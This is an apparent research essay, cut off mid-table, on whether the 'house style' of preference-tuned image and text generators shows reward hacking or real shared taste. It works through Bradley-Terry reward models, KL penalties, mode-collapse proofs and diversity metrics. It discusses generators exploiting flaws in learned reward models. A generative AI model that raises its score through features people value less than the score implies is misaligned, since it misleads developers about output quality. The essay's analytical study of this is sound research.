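# Stylistic Homogenization as Evidence of Reward Exploitation in Generative Models

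## What a house style is and why its cause is disputed

A generative model's house style is a recognizable manner that recurs across its outputs whatever the user asks for. For example, the blog essay *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) describes an "AI Look" shared by pictures from Midjourney, Google's Gemini and OpenAI. The pictures are shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur. The release page Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* describes an image model that the company built with the firm Krea to escape this look, and lists oversaturated textures as a known issue in the field.

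Language models reuse stock material when they write fiction. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked models from four developers to write a story, with no further instructions, and repeatedly got stories set in a lighthouse, often with a keeper named Elias. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) treat recurrent names such as Elias and Elara as an extreme and easily measured case of a wider tendency that also includes stock sensory phrases and sentence patterns.

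Developers train many of these systems to score well with a learned judge of quality, so a house style could mean either that training has exploited a flaw in the judge or that the judge is right and people like glossy pictures. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) define convergence on a narrow set of high-scoring images as "a specific form of reward hacking". This definition assumes that the judge is flawed, which is an empirical question. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), who built an earlier version of the judge that Chen and colleagues work with, argue in *Human Preference Score v2* that the average preference of many people reflects a general human tendency.

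### From pairwise choices to a single score

A generator is a program that produces an output from a prompt by random sampling. A language model builds text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, and repeats. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different outputs, and the generator defines a probability distribution over them. Homogenization, a fall in the variety of outputs, is a change in that distribution, so a single output cannot demonstrate it.

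The first phase of training teaches a generator to imitate a large body of text or images. Developers also want the outputs to be good, but few people can write down a rule for good prose or a good picture. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people can often choose between two responses far more easily than they can write an ideal one. So developers show raters two or more outputs for the same prompt and record which they prefer. Wu and colleagues gathered 798,090 such choices about images.

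A reward model turns these choices into a number for each output. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that every output has a hidden score r and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a one-point lead about 73 percent, and a two-point lead about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Wu and colleagues started with CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a caption, and adjusted it to give the picture the rater had chosen the higher match. The resulting model can score pictures that no rater has seen, which makes it useful as a training target.

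Two properties of such a score matter for the argument about style. First, it combines many people's choices. If 60 percent of choices go to A and 40 percent to B, A leads by about 0.4 points, whether everyone leans slightly toward A or the public is split into two camps with firm and opposite tastes. Krea, as quoted in *the rise of opinionated models*, gives the example of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawing, and says that merging their choices produces a preference too weak to please either. Second, each score applies to a single output. A rater who picks a lighthouse story over its rival hasn't shown whether a hundred more lighthouse stories would be welcome.

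### Preference tuning and the KL penalty

Preference tuning is any training that pushes a generator toward outputs that raters prefer or a reward model scores highly. In the standard form, a reward model scores the generator's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model and adjusts the generator directly on recorded comparisons between outputs. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this stage as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Preference tuning is therefore partly meant to change style, so a change in style alone is weak evidence of malfunction.

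Left to itself, the algorithm would chase the score wherever it led. Developers therefore usually keep a copy of the generator as it was before preference tuning, the reference model, and make departures from it costly. The quantity that training maximizes becomes

average reward − β × KL(tuned generator ‖ reference model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned distribution has moved. To compute it, one takes the tuned generator's outputs, asks for each how many times more probable tuning has made it, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. Suppose the reference model sets one story in a hundred in a lighthouse and the tuned model sets half of them there. If nothing else changes, the divergence is about 1.6. With β at 0.1 the shift costs 0.16 points of reward, and it pays if the average score rises by more than that.

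Developers add the penalty because they expect optimizing the reward to cause problems. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", and Liu and colleagues warn that without a restraint the generator may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. But the KL penalty treats a new manner that readers love the same as an equally large departure that merely inflates the score. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that existing remedies moderate the size of the reward signal without changing its direction.

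### Exploitation without an objective standard

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines it relative to a base policy, which for a generator is the reference model. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy then pushes the true reward below the base policy's level. A tuned generator may therefore produce mediocre work without reward hacking, as long as its true reward stays at or above the reference model's.

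Neither definition is easy to apply to beauty or good writing, where we can ask people for their judgments but cannot look up the true reward. For matters of taste, exploitation means raising the reward score through features that the people whose judgment it represents value less than the score implies. The Bradley–Terry formula makes this fairly exact. If tuned pictures outscore the reference model's pictures by two points, raters should choose them about 88 percent of the time. If raters choose them only 60 percent of the time, the score overstates their preference, even though they still like the new pictures better. Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold would not count that as hacking, so the definition for taste is more inclusive. It also depends on the score keeping its original scale, which a developer would have to check.

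In an example from Chen and colleagues, a generator responded to a prompt for minimalism with an oily, over-rendered image, which the reward model scored high and a human scored low. Controlled training experiments on glossy images can test how general this is.

This kind of exploitation is usually thought to target a narrow reward peak, a small region of possible outputs that the reward model scores above everything around it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains how such regions arise. Raters compare only a tiny sample of possible outputs. Elsewhere the reward model extrapolates from surface features that happened to accompany approval in the sample, such as length in text or high contrast in images. If contrast went with approval over the ordinary range, the reward model may keep adding points for it well past the range that any rater saw.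 Strong optimization then moves the generator into these thinly covered regions because the unusually high scores are there.

The peak is narrow when the score drops sharply outside one manner, so that any departure from it lowers the reward. If many manners scored about equally well, the generator could keep them all without losing reward. The peak may also be narrow only in style. A reward can leave the subject of a picture free but give low scores to every surface that is not glossy, and then portraits and teapots come out with the same shine. A narrow peak is not necessarily false, since people might really have a sharp preference for that one manner, in which case a perfect reward model would have the same peak.

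### Four explanations of convergence

The exploitation explanation is that the generator converges on a style because the reward model scores that style very highly, and higher than the people whose choices trained the reward model would.

Under shared taste, people have common preferences that exist independently of any reward model, and the generator has learned to match them. This is the natural reading of Wu and colleagues' remark about averages. They grant that preferences are diverse but hold that a model trained on many annotators can still learn the common part. If they are right, a house style is popular for the same reasons as other popular styles, and complaints about it come from a minority with different tastes or from people who have seen too much of it.

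Optimization can concentrate a model's output even when the score is accurate and people agree only slightly. Suppose raters favour evening light over fog by 55 to 45, and the reward model records this margin exactly. Training that maximizes the average score will still favour evening light, making the output nearly uniform even though the raters were almost evenly split. For image generators, *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) connects the effect to a weak KL penalty, because minor differences in reward become very large differences in probability as the penalty's weight, β, falls. Even a correct reward provably narrows output, so variety can be lost without any single comparison misrepresenting anyone's taste.

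These three accounts apply to one generator at a time. A fourth, common origin, attributes the resemblance between generators to shared data, shared reward models or training on one another's outputs. *The rise of opinionated models* quotes Krea's complaint that developers rely on the same few aesthetic scorers. One of these, LAION Aesthetics, is by Krea's account heavily biased toward women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. Developers commonly use it to select training pictures, so its bias can enter a generator before preference tuning begins. For text, Hamilton and Mimno found their lighthouse vocabulary in preference data that all current models have probably used. Mozo Quesada and colleagues add that synthetic text returns as training data for later models. Common origin doesn't explain why the source had that style in the first place, and generators trained with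 the same scorer will resemble one another whether the scorer is sound or faulty.

The four proposed causes can easily act together. For example, raters might have a mild but real preference for soft light, which the reward model exaggerates because its training data included few good pictures with harsh light. A low β then lets training remove most other lighting, and three more developers adopt the same reward model. The resulting look would have no single cause, although one could still ask how much each of the four contributed.

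In a mixed case, the reward accurately reflects its raters' preferences, but the raters do not represent the public. Wu and colleagues collected their choices from 57 contractors, only 7 of whom were 35 or older. The contractors had no special training in art, and the researchers acknowledge that the dataset may carry the contractors' bias. The written guidelines asked them to consider both "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", which may not be the same thing. A generator tuned on such a score could please those 57 people as much as the score predicts and still miss what most people want. This may well be exploitation if the developer presents the score as a measure of human preference in general, but not if the score is meant to represent only the contractors.

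Faithful raters can also mislead by judging a quality other than the one the developer wanted judged. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, report that people rank faces they find attractive as better images even when told to judge fidelity, and that most of the preference-trained reward models they examined inherit this bias. Typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer the more familiar of two otherwise equal outputs, is a similar problem. The reward model correctly records a sincere preference, but it is doubtful whether the developer wanted to reward familiarity.

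### When an observation counts as evidence

An observation is evidence for exploitation over shared taste only if it is more probable under exploitation than under shared taste. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. A ratio of one means the observation favors neither explanation, however striking it looks. The further the ratio is from one, the more the observation should change a reasonable person's view.

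A glossy house style is easy to notice but can be weak evidence of exploitation, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the style would appear with probability 0.9 if exploitation were at work and 0.8 if people simply liked gloss. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so someone who began at even odds should now put the probability of exploitation at about 53 percent. Suppose instead that new raters do not prefer the glossy pictures by as much as the score predicts, and that this result has probability 0.7 under exploitation and 0.1 under shared taste. The ratio is 7, so the same person should move from even odds to about 88 percent.

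The ratio depends on which rival explanation is considered, as Elias the lighthouse keeper shows. Hamilton and Mimno report that the name and the setting are far rarer in published novels than in the models' stories. This is some evidence against shared taste, because writers and publishers who compete for readers would probably supply more lighthouse stories if readers craved them. It is not decisive, since readers may enjoy things that authors seldom offer. This rarity hardly helps distinguish exploitation from common origin. It is more useful to know that models from four developers produce the same story, because flaws in separately built reward models would have to coincide by chance to produce one Elias, whereas shared preference data would routinely produce him.

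## Theory: why even a correct reward narrows the output

Training that maximizes an average score reduces variety even when the score records people's preferences perfectly. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi et al., 2024) gave an early proof of this in work on preference-tuned image generators, and *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) gave another for preference-tuned language models.

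### Maximizing an average score

Suppose a generator can produce only three pictures for a prompt, and the reward model scores them 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0. If the generator produces them equally often, its average score is 2.3. Shifting probability to the first picture from either of the others raises the average, though only slightly when it comes from the second. The average keeps rising until the generator always produces the first picture, even though the second is almost as good.

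To prove this in general, let p(y) be the probability of output y, r(y) its score and r_max the highest score. The average score is the sum of p(y) × r(y) over all outputs. No r(y) exceeds r_max and the probabilities add up to one, so the average cannot exceed r_max. It equals r_max only if every output with a positive probability has the top score. If only one output has the top score, the generator with the highest possible average produces that output every time.

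Xiao and colleagues call this result almost trivial. In Lemma 1, Jena and colleagues prove a version for continuous spaces such as images. For each prompt, the optimum is a Dirac delta, a distribution that puts all its probability on a single point.

The lemma assumes a unique maximum. If several outputs tie for the top score, any mixture of them is optimal, so an optimal generator could be varied or monotonous. Jena and colleagues cover this case in their appendix and add the assumption that the reward is not flat at its top, which rules out a whole region of different pictures sharing the top score. Exact ties are unlikely when a reward model outputs a finely graded number, but they are normal when the reward is a pass or a fail.

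Variety disappears because the average score counts each output separately. An output contributes its probability times its score, whatever else the generator produces, so the hundredth copy of the best picture counts as much as the first. Jena and colleagues point out that the proof applies to any training algorithm and any reward, including one based on how well an image compresses.

For the same reason, a better scorer does not restore variety. Clark and colleagues, who developed a method called DRaFT for tuning image generators directly on a reward model, tried switching off random parts of the reward model during training. According to Jena and colleagues, the images still collapsed when more than 95 percent of it was off. Their explanation is that maximizing the average over many random versions of a reward is the same as maximizing a single reward, the mean of those versions, so the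 lemma still applies. The same argument applies when a developer averages several reward models or hires more raters. The resulting score may well be more accurate, but its optimum is still a single output.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

The KL penalty changes the optimum. For one prompt, the penalized reward is

sum over y of p(y) × [ r(y) − β ln( p(y) / p_ref(y) ) ]

where p_ref(y) is the probability of y under the reference model. The solution is

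p*(y) = p_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and rearrange to get r(y) = β ln( p*(y) / p_ref(y) ) + β ln Z. Putting this expression for r(y) into the first formula cancels p_ref and leaves

β ln Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on p. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*. So only p* maximizes the penalized reward. Xiao and colleagues give essentially this proof and credit the formula to Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 paper on direct preference optimization.

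The formula is easier to interpret as a comparison of two outputs, A and B, because Z drops out:

p*(A) / p*(B) = [ p_ref(A) / p_ref(B) ] × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Tuning multiplies the odds between two outputs by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in their scores. Halving β squares that factor.

Xiao and colleagues give the example of a near-tie in which 51 percent of raters prefer one response and 49 percent prefer the other. Maximizing the reward without a penalty gives the first response every time. The same example also shows how much a penalty helps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 51 to 49 split corresponds to a score difference of ln(51/49), or about 0.040. For simplicity, suppose that each of two styles consists of one output and that the reference model produces them equally often.

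| β | Factor by which tuning multiplies the odds | Share of the favored style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 1.49 | about 60% |
| 0.01 | about 55 | about 98% |
| 0.001 | about 2.4 × 10^17 | practically 100% |

The reward is equally accurate in all four rows, but the output narrows much sooner when the majority is larger. Xiao and colleagues calculate that at a β of 0.1, a response that more than 70 percent of raters favor makes up more than 99 percent of the output.

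Even a weak preference, correctly reflected in the reward model, can produce a striking house style. In the earlier example, tuning raises the share of lighthouse stories from one in a hundred to half, which multiplies their odds by 99. If all lighthouse stories share one score and all other stories share another, this shift requires a score difference of 0.1 × ln 99, or about 0.46, at a β of 0.1. That difference corresponds to raters choosing the lighthouse story 61 percent of the time. At a β of 0.01, they would need to choose it only a little over 51 percent of the time.

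### Whether the penalty prevents collapse

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that KL and entropy penalties prevent mode collapse, in which a generator's output concentrates on one or a few kinds of result. The proof relies on the exponential factor never being zero, so any output possible under the reference model remains possible. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual penalized objective often makes collapse the correct solution.

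The two papers do not conflict mathematically, because they use "collapse" differently. In the last row of the table, the less favored style still has a positive probability, so it has not collapsed in the first paper's sense. But it would appear about once in 2.4 × 10^17 outputs, too rarely for any user to notice. The practical sense used by GX-Chen and colleagues is the relevant one for questions about house style.

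GX-Chen and colleagues also examine the case where two outputs have equal rewards. The exponential factor is then one at every β, so tuning does not change their relative frequencies. If people like woodcuts and oil paintings equally, but the reference model produces nine oil paintings for every woodcut, the tuned generator will keep that nine-to-one ratio even if β is lowered. The imbalance comes from the data or earlier training behind the reference model, since neither the raters nor the reward model prefers oil paintings.

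GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, which raises the reward of good but rare outputs until the formula gives them the same probability as good common ones. In the woodcut example at a β of 0.1, this takes a bonus of 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22. They report more diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in models that design molecules. But the bonus also makes the reward a less accurate measure of people's preferences. Read as a Bradley–Terry score, the new reward implies that people choose the woodcut about 55 percent of the time, although the example assumes they are indifferent. Since a less accurate reward can produce more variety, one cannot infer from how varied a model's output is whether its reward was right.

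### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues stress that the distortion persists even with an oracle reward, a reward model that fully represents human preferences. Earlier researchers had often blamed skewed output on reward models that were too simple to capture complex preferences or that had overfitted a small set of comparisons. Xiao and colleagues do not deny these problems, but they argue that solving them would still leave a bias that comes from the objective.

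The bias has two sources: a β below one exaggerates the majority's preference, as in the 51 to 49 example, and the reference model adds its own bias even when β is one. If 70 percent of raters prefer A but the reference model produces B nine times as often as A, the tuned generator produces A only about 21 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which a minority preference almost disappears from the output. They show that replacing the KL divergence with other measures in the same mathematical family does not remove the problem.

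To see whether such extremes occur, they sampled pairs of responses from two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference models usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were spread much more evenly. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and falls quickly as the text gets longer. Two stories in the same style can therefore differ enormously in probability because one is longer, whereas the probability of a style is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts written in it. Extreme odds between individual texts therefore don't establish how uneven the odds between styles are.

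As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching. Instead of seeking the highest average score, the generator should produce each response as often as the preference model predicts that people would choose it:

p(y) = e^(r(y)) / (sum of e^(r(y')) over all responses y')

Two responses that split raters 51 to 49 then appear in the ratio 51 to 49. They show that to reach this goal, the training objective must add −ln p(y) to the reward, apart from terms that do not affect the solution. The average of −ln p(y) is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Preference matching is therefore equivalent to a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference model that makes every possible response equally likely.

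That equivalence also explains why the first version of the method failed. The entropy term rewards spreading probability over all possible sequences of tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard tuning. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, and a very high value usually means the text is incoherent. The researchers therefore applied the entropy term only to responses whose probability under the reference model exceeded a threshold, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

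Xiao and colleagues measured the divergence between this conditional version's choices and the reward model's preferences, which is zero for a perfect match. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The tuned models nevertheless tended to have lower entropy than models with standard tuning, so matching the raters' proportions more closely evidently does not guarantee more variety. For Llama-2-7B at a β of one, for example, the entropy was 0.79 with a middle threshold setting and 1.05 with the ordinary KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method may concentrate the model on responses above the threshold.

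An exact match is also not always desirable. If 90 percent of people reject a picture because the hands have six fingers, few users would want such hands in one picture out of ten. Xiao and colleagues therefore require matching only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion or preference. Another problem is that the formula assigns a share to each output, whereas people care about the share of each style. If one style has a thousand possible outputs and another has only ten, and all of them score equally, the first style gets a hundred times the second's share.

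### When many outputs tie for the top score

Much of the recent theoretical work studies pass-or-fail rewards, which violate the lemma's assumption of a unique maximum. Developers use these rewards to train language models on mathematics and other problems where a program can check the answer. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the unpenalized objective gives the same score to a model that repeats one correct answer and a model that gives every correct answer in turn. Adding a KL penalty makes the optimum unique. As β approaches zero, this optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions among its correct answers unchanged.

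In theory, then, these models should lose little of their variety among correct answers, but Dymetman notes that in practice they often do lose it. Their accuracy on a single attempt rises, but given many attempts, they may solve a narrower range of problems than the model could before training.

Dymetman attributes this to limited capacity, because a real network cannot represent every distribution and can only approximate the ideal one. He illustrates the problem with five possible answers, three of them correct, for which the ideal shares are 20, 44 and 36 percent. One approximation keeps those proportions but is correct only 93 percent of the time. Another is correct 98 percent of the time but puts 88 percent of its output on a single answer. Dymetman shows that the second scores higher when β is small enough. With his numbers, this happens below a β of about 0.06, where the five points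 of extra accuracy outweigh the larger departure from the reference model.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, locate a cause in the course of training itself, which operates even in a model that can represent any distribution. They study exact gradient ascent on the average reward, a form of training that changes the model continuously in the direction of fastest improvement. Their main result is

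rate of change of ln( p_i / p_j ) = p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

Here p_i is the current probability of outcome i, and a_i is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. If two outcomes have the same reward, they have the same advantage a, and the right-hand side becomes (p_i − p_j) × a. When a is positive, the gap between the more common outcome and the less common one grows. For example, suppose a model gives one correct answer 50 percent of the time, another correct answer 40 percent of the time and a wrong answer 10 percent of the time. Training widens the gap between the two correct answers even though they are equally good.

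The feedback depends on some outputs scoring worse than others. If every output scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the proportions would not change. This also reconciles the result with Dymetman's. All mixtures of correct answers have the same average reward, but as training moves toward them, it favors whichever answer was most likely at the start.

Sinha and colleagues tested the mechanism on a grid with two equally rewarding destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A standard algorithm found both destinations early in training but ended up going almost exclusively to the one with more paths. Their correction divides the reward for an outcome by how often the model currently produces it, and with this change the model kept visiting both.

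They also trained language models on reasoning problems for which the full set of valid answers is known. On problems about cause and effect, the standard algorithm found 16 percent of the valid answers and the corrected one found 44 percent, although both used a KL penalty. The gap cannot come from a judge's distorted taste, because validity in these problems does not depend on taste. This is some of the clearest evidence that the choice of objective affects variety independently of any fault in the reward.

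Sinha and colleagues go further and call collapse inevitable whatever penalty developers use. The theorem does not support this for penalized training, because a penalty changes the objective and makes the optimum p*, which keeps every output possible. In their discussion, they make the more moderate claim that penalties soften the effect.

Their correction would also be awkward to apply to taste. It is meant to make a model produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards, but Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so adding ten points to every score would leave all predicted choices unchanged but make the target proportions nearly equal. Someone would also have to decide which pictures count as the same outcome.

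### Two meanings of reward hacking

Researchers who agree on this mathematics still disagree about whether to call the narrowing reward hacking. In a passage that Jena and colleagues quote, Clark and colleagues write that reward hacking "points to deficiencies in existing rewards", and they see finding such gaps as a step toward fixing them. Jena and colleagues reject this diagnosis. They use "reward hacking" for a generator that produces only a very small subset of possible samples, and they conclude from Lemma 1 that maximizing expected reward is at fault.

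The 51 to 49 example counts as reward hacking under only one of the two usages. At a β of 0.01, an accurate reward leads the generator to produce the favored style 98 percent of the time. Jena and colleagues would call this reward hacking, but Clark and colleagues would not, because the reward has no defect. The formal definitions by Skalse and colleagues and by Laidlaw and colleagues would not cover it either, since the true average reward has gone up. The generator also hasn't exploited an inflated score, because new raters would still choose the favored style 51 percent of the time, as the score predicts.

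The loss of variety that Jena and colleagues describe is a real problem for users, and they can define reward hacking to include it. But on their definition, every sufficiently homogenized generator is reward hacking, even one with a perfect reward. The label therefore can't show whether a generator's reward misrepresents people's taste, which is the point in dispute between exploitation and shared taste. Chen and colleagues' definition has the same problem. Since the lemma predicts narrow output from both accurate and inaccurate rewards, narrowness alone has a likelihood ratio close to one between the two explanations.

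The content of the narrow output can be more informative than its narrowness. Jena and colleagues describe reward-hacked images as having overly saturated textures and low diversity, but Lemma 1 explains only the low diversity. If the reward were accurate, the one surviving picture would be the one people like best. Heavy saturation therefore needs a separate explanation, either that the reward model overrates it or that people enjoy it.

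### From one prompt to a house style

The theory explicitly assumes that training runs to completion in a network with unlimited capacity. Real training stops earlier, so a released generator may be more varied than the theory's optimum. Xiao and colleagues argue that stopping early reduces the bias but cannot remove it, because training still moves toward a biased target.

Limiting how much of a model can change during training does not reliably protect variety. Jena and colleagues saw severe loss of diversity even when they trained only a small set of added weights and left the rest of the image generator fixed. They also found that a penalty weight of 10 worked well for Stable Diffusion XL but made training break down for the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4. The formula has no term for such differences between networks, so we cannot calculate how much variety a real generator has lost from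 its penalty weight alone.

A larger gap is that Lemma 1 applies to each prompt separately, so it does not imply that outputs for different prompts will look alike. It predicts that a request for a teapot will always produce the highest-scoring teapot and a request for a portrait the highest-scoring portrait. If that teapot were a pencil sketch and that portrait an oil painting, an optimal generator would repeat the same image for each prompt without having a house style across them.

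This kind of optimization can produce a house style only if something connects the prompts. The reward model may add points for the same feature, such as gloss, on every prompt. If it favors glossy pictures 51 to 49, and the reference model produces glossy and non-glossy pictures equally often, a β of 0.01 makes about 98 percent of pictures glossy. The network may also connect the prompts, because the same weights produce every picture, and a change that improves the score on some prompts can alter the surfaces in others. The formula leaves out this second route because it treats the distribution for each prompt as freely adjustable.

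The first route is compatible with both exploitation and shared taste. The small advantage for gloss may reflect a reward model's faulty extrapolation or a real preference. In either case, optimization under a weak penalty turns that advantage into a nearly universal style.

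## How variety is measured in images and text

Researchers can measure variety among a generator's outputs for one prompt, among its outputs for different prompts, or among the outputs of different generators. A house style is mainly a similarity across prompts, but many tests of image generators measure variety one prompt at a time. *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, for example, generated 40 pictures for each prompt. A generator could do well on such a test by varying the pose and background in its pictures for each prompt, even if all its pictures, from teapots to portraits, had the same shine.

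*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compares language models using three scales of diversity from ecology. Alpha diversity is the average variety within each model, beta diversity is the variety among the models' average outputs, and gamma diversity is the variety of all outputs pooled together. If fifteen models produced the same wide range of stories, alpha and gamma would be high and beta would be close to zero.

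Whether a set of images counts as diverse also depends on which feature should vary. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two sets of pictures was more diverse. Some sets showed one kind of object with a varying attribute, such as apples of different colors. Others showed different objects that shared the attribute. When the question did not name the attribute, people gave the intended answer only 30 percent of the time for sets of four pictures, which is about chance. Naming the attribute raised this to 82.5 percent. For sets of eight, naming it raised accuracy from 26.7 to 53.3 percent, and asking people to count the variants first raised it to 77.9 percent. Similarly, a rater shown ten subjects in one style needs to know whether to judge the variety of subjects or of styles.

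### Shift and shrinkage

Preference tuning can cause a shift, in which a generator's outputs move to a new region but stay as spread out as before. It can also cause a shrinkage, in which their spread decreases. A generator that used to produce a wide range of blurry photographs and now produces an equally wide range of sharp ones has undergone a shift.

Some common measures penalize both changes. Fréchet Inception distance (FID) starts from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained network, the encoder, assigns to pictures or texts so that similar ones get similar lists. It compares two sets of pictures by the mean μ of their embeddings and by the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the embeddings vary around that mean:

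FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID is zero when both the means and the covariances match. Recall is the share of the reference model's pictures that fall in the neighborhood of some picture from the tuned generator. If tuning moves every picture far enough, recall drops to zero even if the spread stays the same.

Jena and colleagues wanted a measure that responds only to spread, because a tuned generator is supposed to move away from its reference model to some extent. Their spectral distance uses the eigenvalues λ of each covariance matrix, which are the variances along the set's main directions of variation, in order of size:

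spectral distance = sum over i of ( λᵢ of set 1 − λᵢ of set 2 )²

Moving or rotating a whole set does not change its eigenvalues, so its distance from the original is zero. A second version compares the logarithms of the eigenvalues, so halving the variance has the same effect in a wide direction as in a narrow one.

FID and the spectral distance can rank two generators in opposite orders, even when only one feature is measured. Suppose that feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the reference model's pictures. One tuned generator has a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation, and another has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. FID is 4 for the first and 0.49 for the second, so the narrow generator is closer to the reference model by FID. The spectral distance is 0 for the first and about 0.83 for the second, so the first is closer by that measure.

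The spectral distance can still miss a house style, because it does not depend on which features vary. If tuning made pictures vary less in style and more in subject by the same amount, the eigenvalues could stay the same. Because the differences are squared, the distance also doesn't show whether the spread rose or fell, and random visual noise can offset a real loss of variety.

A house style usually shifts the average of a feature and narrows its spread. As pictures become glossier, their average gloss rises, and if nearly all of them become glossy, gloss varies less from one picture to the next. Measuring a house style therefore requires both the average and the spread.

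### Distances between pictures

The simplest measure of variety is the average distance between all pairs of pictures in a set, where a higher average means more variety. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) use two distances, LPIPS and DreamSim, in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*. *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (2025) reports the average pairwise similarity instead, so a lower number means more variety.

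LPIPS passes two pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal responses location by location, weighting them to match people's judgments about small image patches. Because the comparison is local, moving a teapot across the frame or adding film grain or other noise can increase the distance considerably. DreamSim compares embeddings of whole pictures, tuned to match people's choices about which of two pictures looks more like a third. It comes closer to measuring overall resemblance, including subject and layout.

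Neither distance separates style from subject. A glossy teapot and a glossy portrait are far apart by both measures, so averaging over different prompts mostly measures the variety of the prompts. Among images from one prompt, mistakes can count as variety. A generator that sometimes draws a cat when the user asks for a teapot will have a higher average distance than one that always draws teapots.

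Kang and colleagues distinguish diversity collapse from semantic collapse, in which the content becomes unrecognizable. They check for semantic collapse by scoring how well images match their prompts. But these scores come from reward models, and a reward model biased toward glossy images could give high scores to a generator whose images are too glossy.

Style descriptors are encoders designed to represent a picture's style rather than its subject. One of them, CSD (contrastive style descriptors), was trained on labeled examples to give similar embeddings to pictures in the same style. Researchers usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If pictures of unrelated subjects have CSD embeddings with high cosine similarity, they probably share a style.

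The encoder is unlikely to separate style from subject completely, because certain styles and subjects often appear together in its training examples. It may learn gardens and rivers along with brushwork from Impressionist paintings. It may also be more sensitive to the difference between Cubism and Baroque than to differences that matter in photographs, such as whether skin looks waxy or natural.

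Other encoders leave out the features that make up a glossy look. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) measures variety with SSCD, an encoder designed to disregard photometric variation, such as changes in brightness and contrast. This makes SSCD useful for finding repeated compositions, but a variety score based on it would hardly change if every picture came out overexposed.

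### The four measures in DivGenBench

Chen and colleagues built the DivGenBench benchmark to test whether preference-tuned generators can still produce a wide range of pictures on request. Its 3,200 prompts name the features that should vary, with 800 prompts each for identity, style, layout and tone. The identity prompts ask for portraits, drawing on three ages, six ethnicities, two genders and 40 physical features. The style prompts pair one of 27 art styles with an ordinary subject, such as a fire hydrant in the style of Rococo. The layout prompts ask for two to five objects of one kind, from a list of 80. The tone prompts use 18 descriptions of saturation, contrast or brightness, such as "dimly lit".

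| Measure | What it calculates | Better direction |
|---|---|---|
| Identity Divergence Score (IDS) | average cosine similarity between face embeddings | lower |
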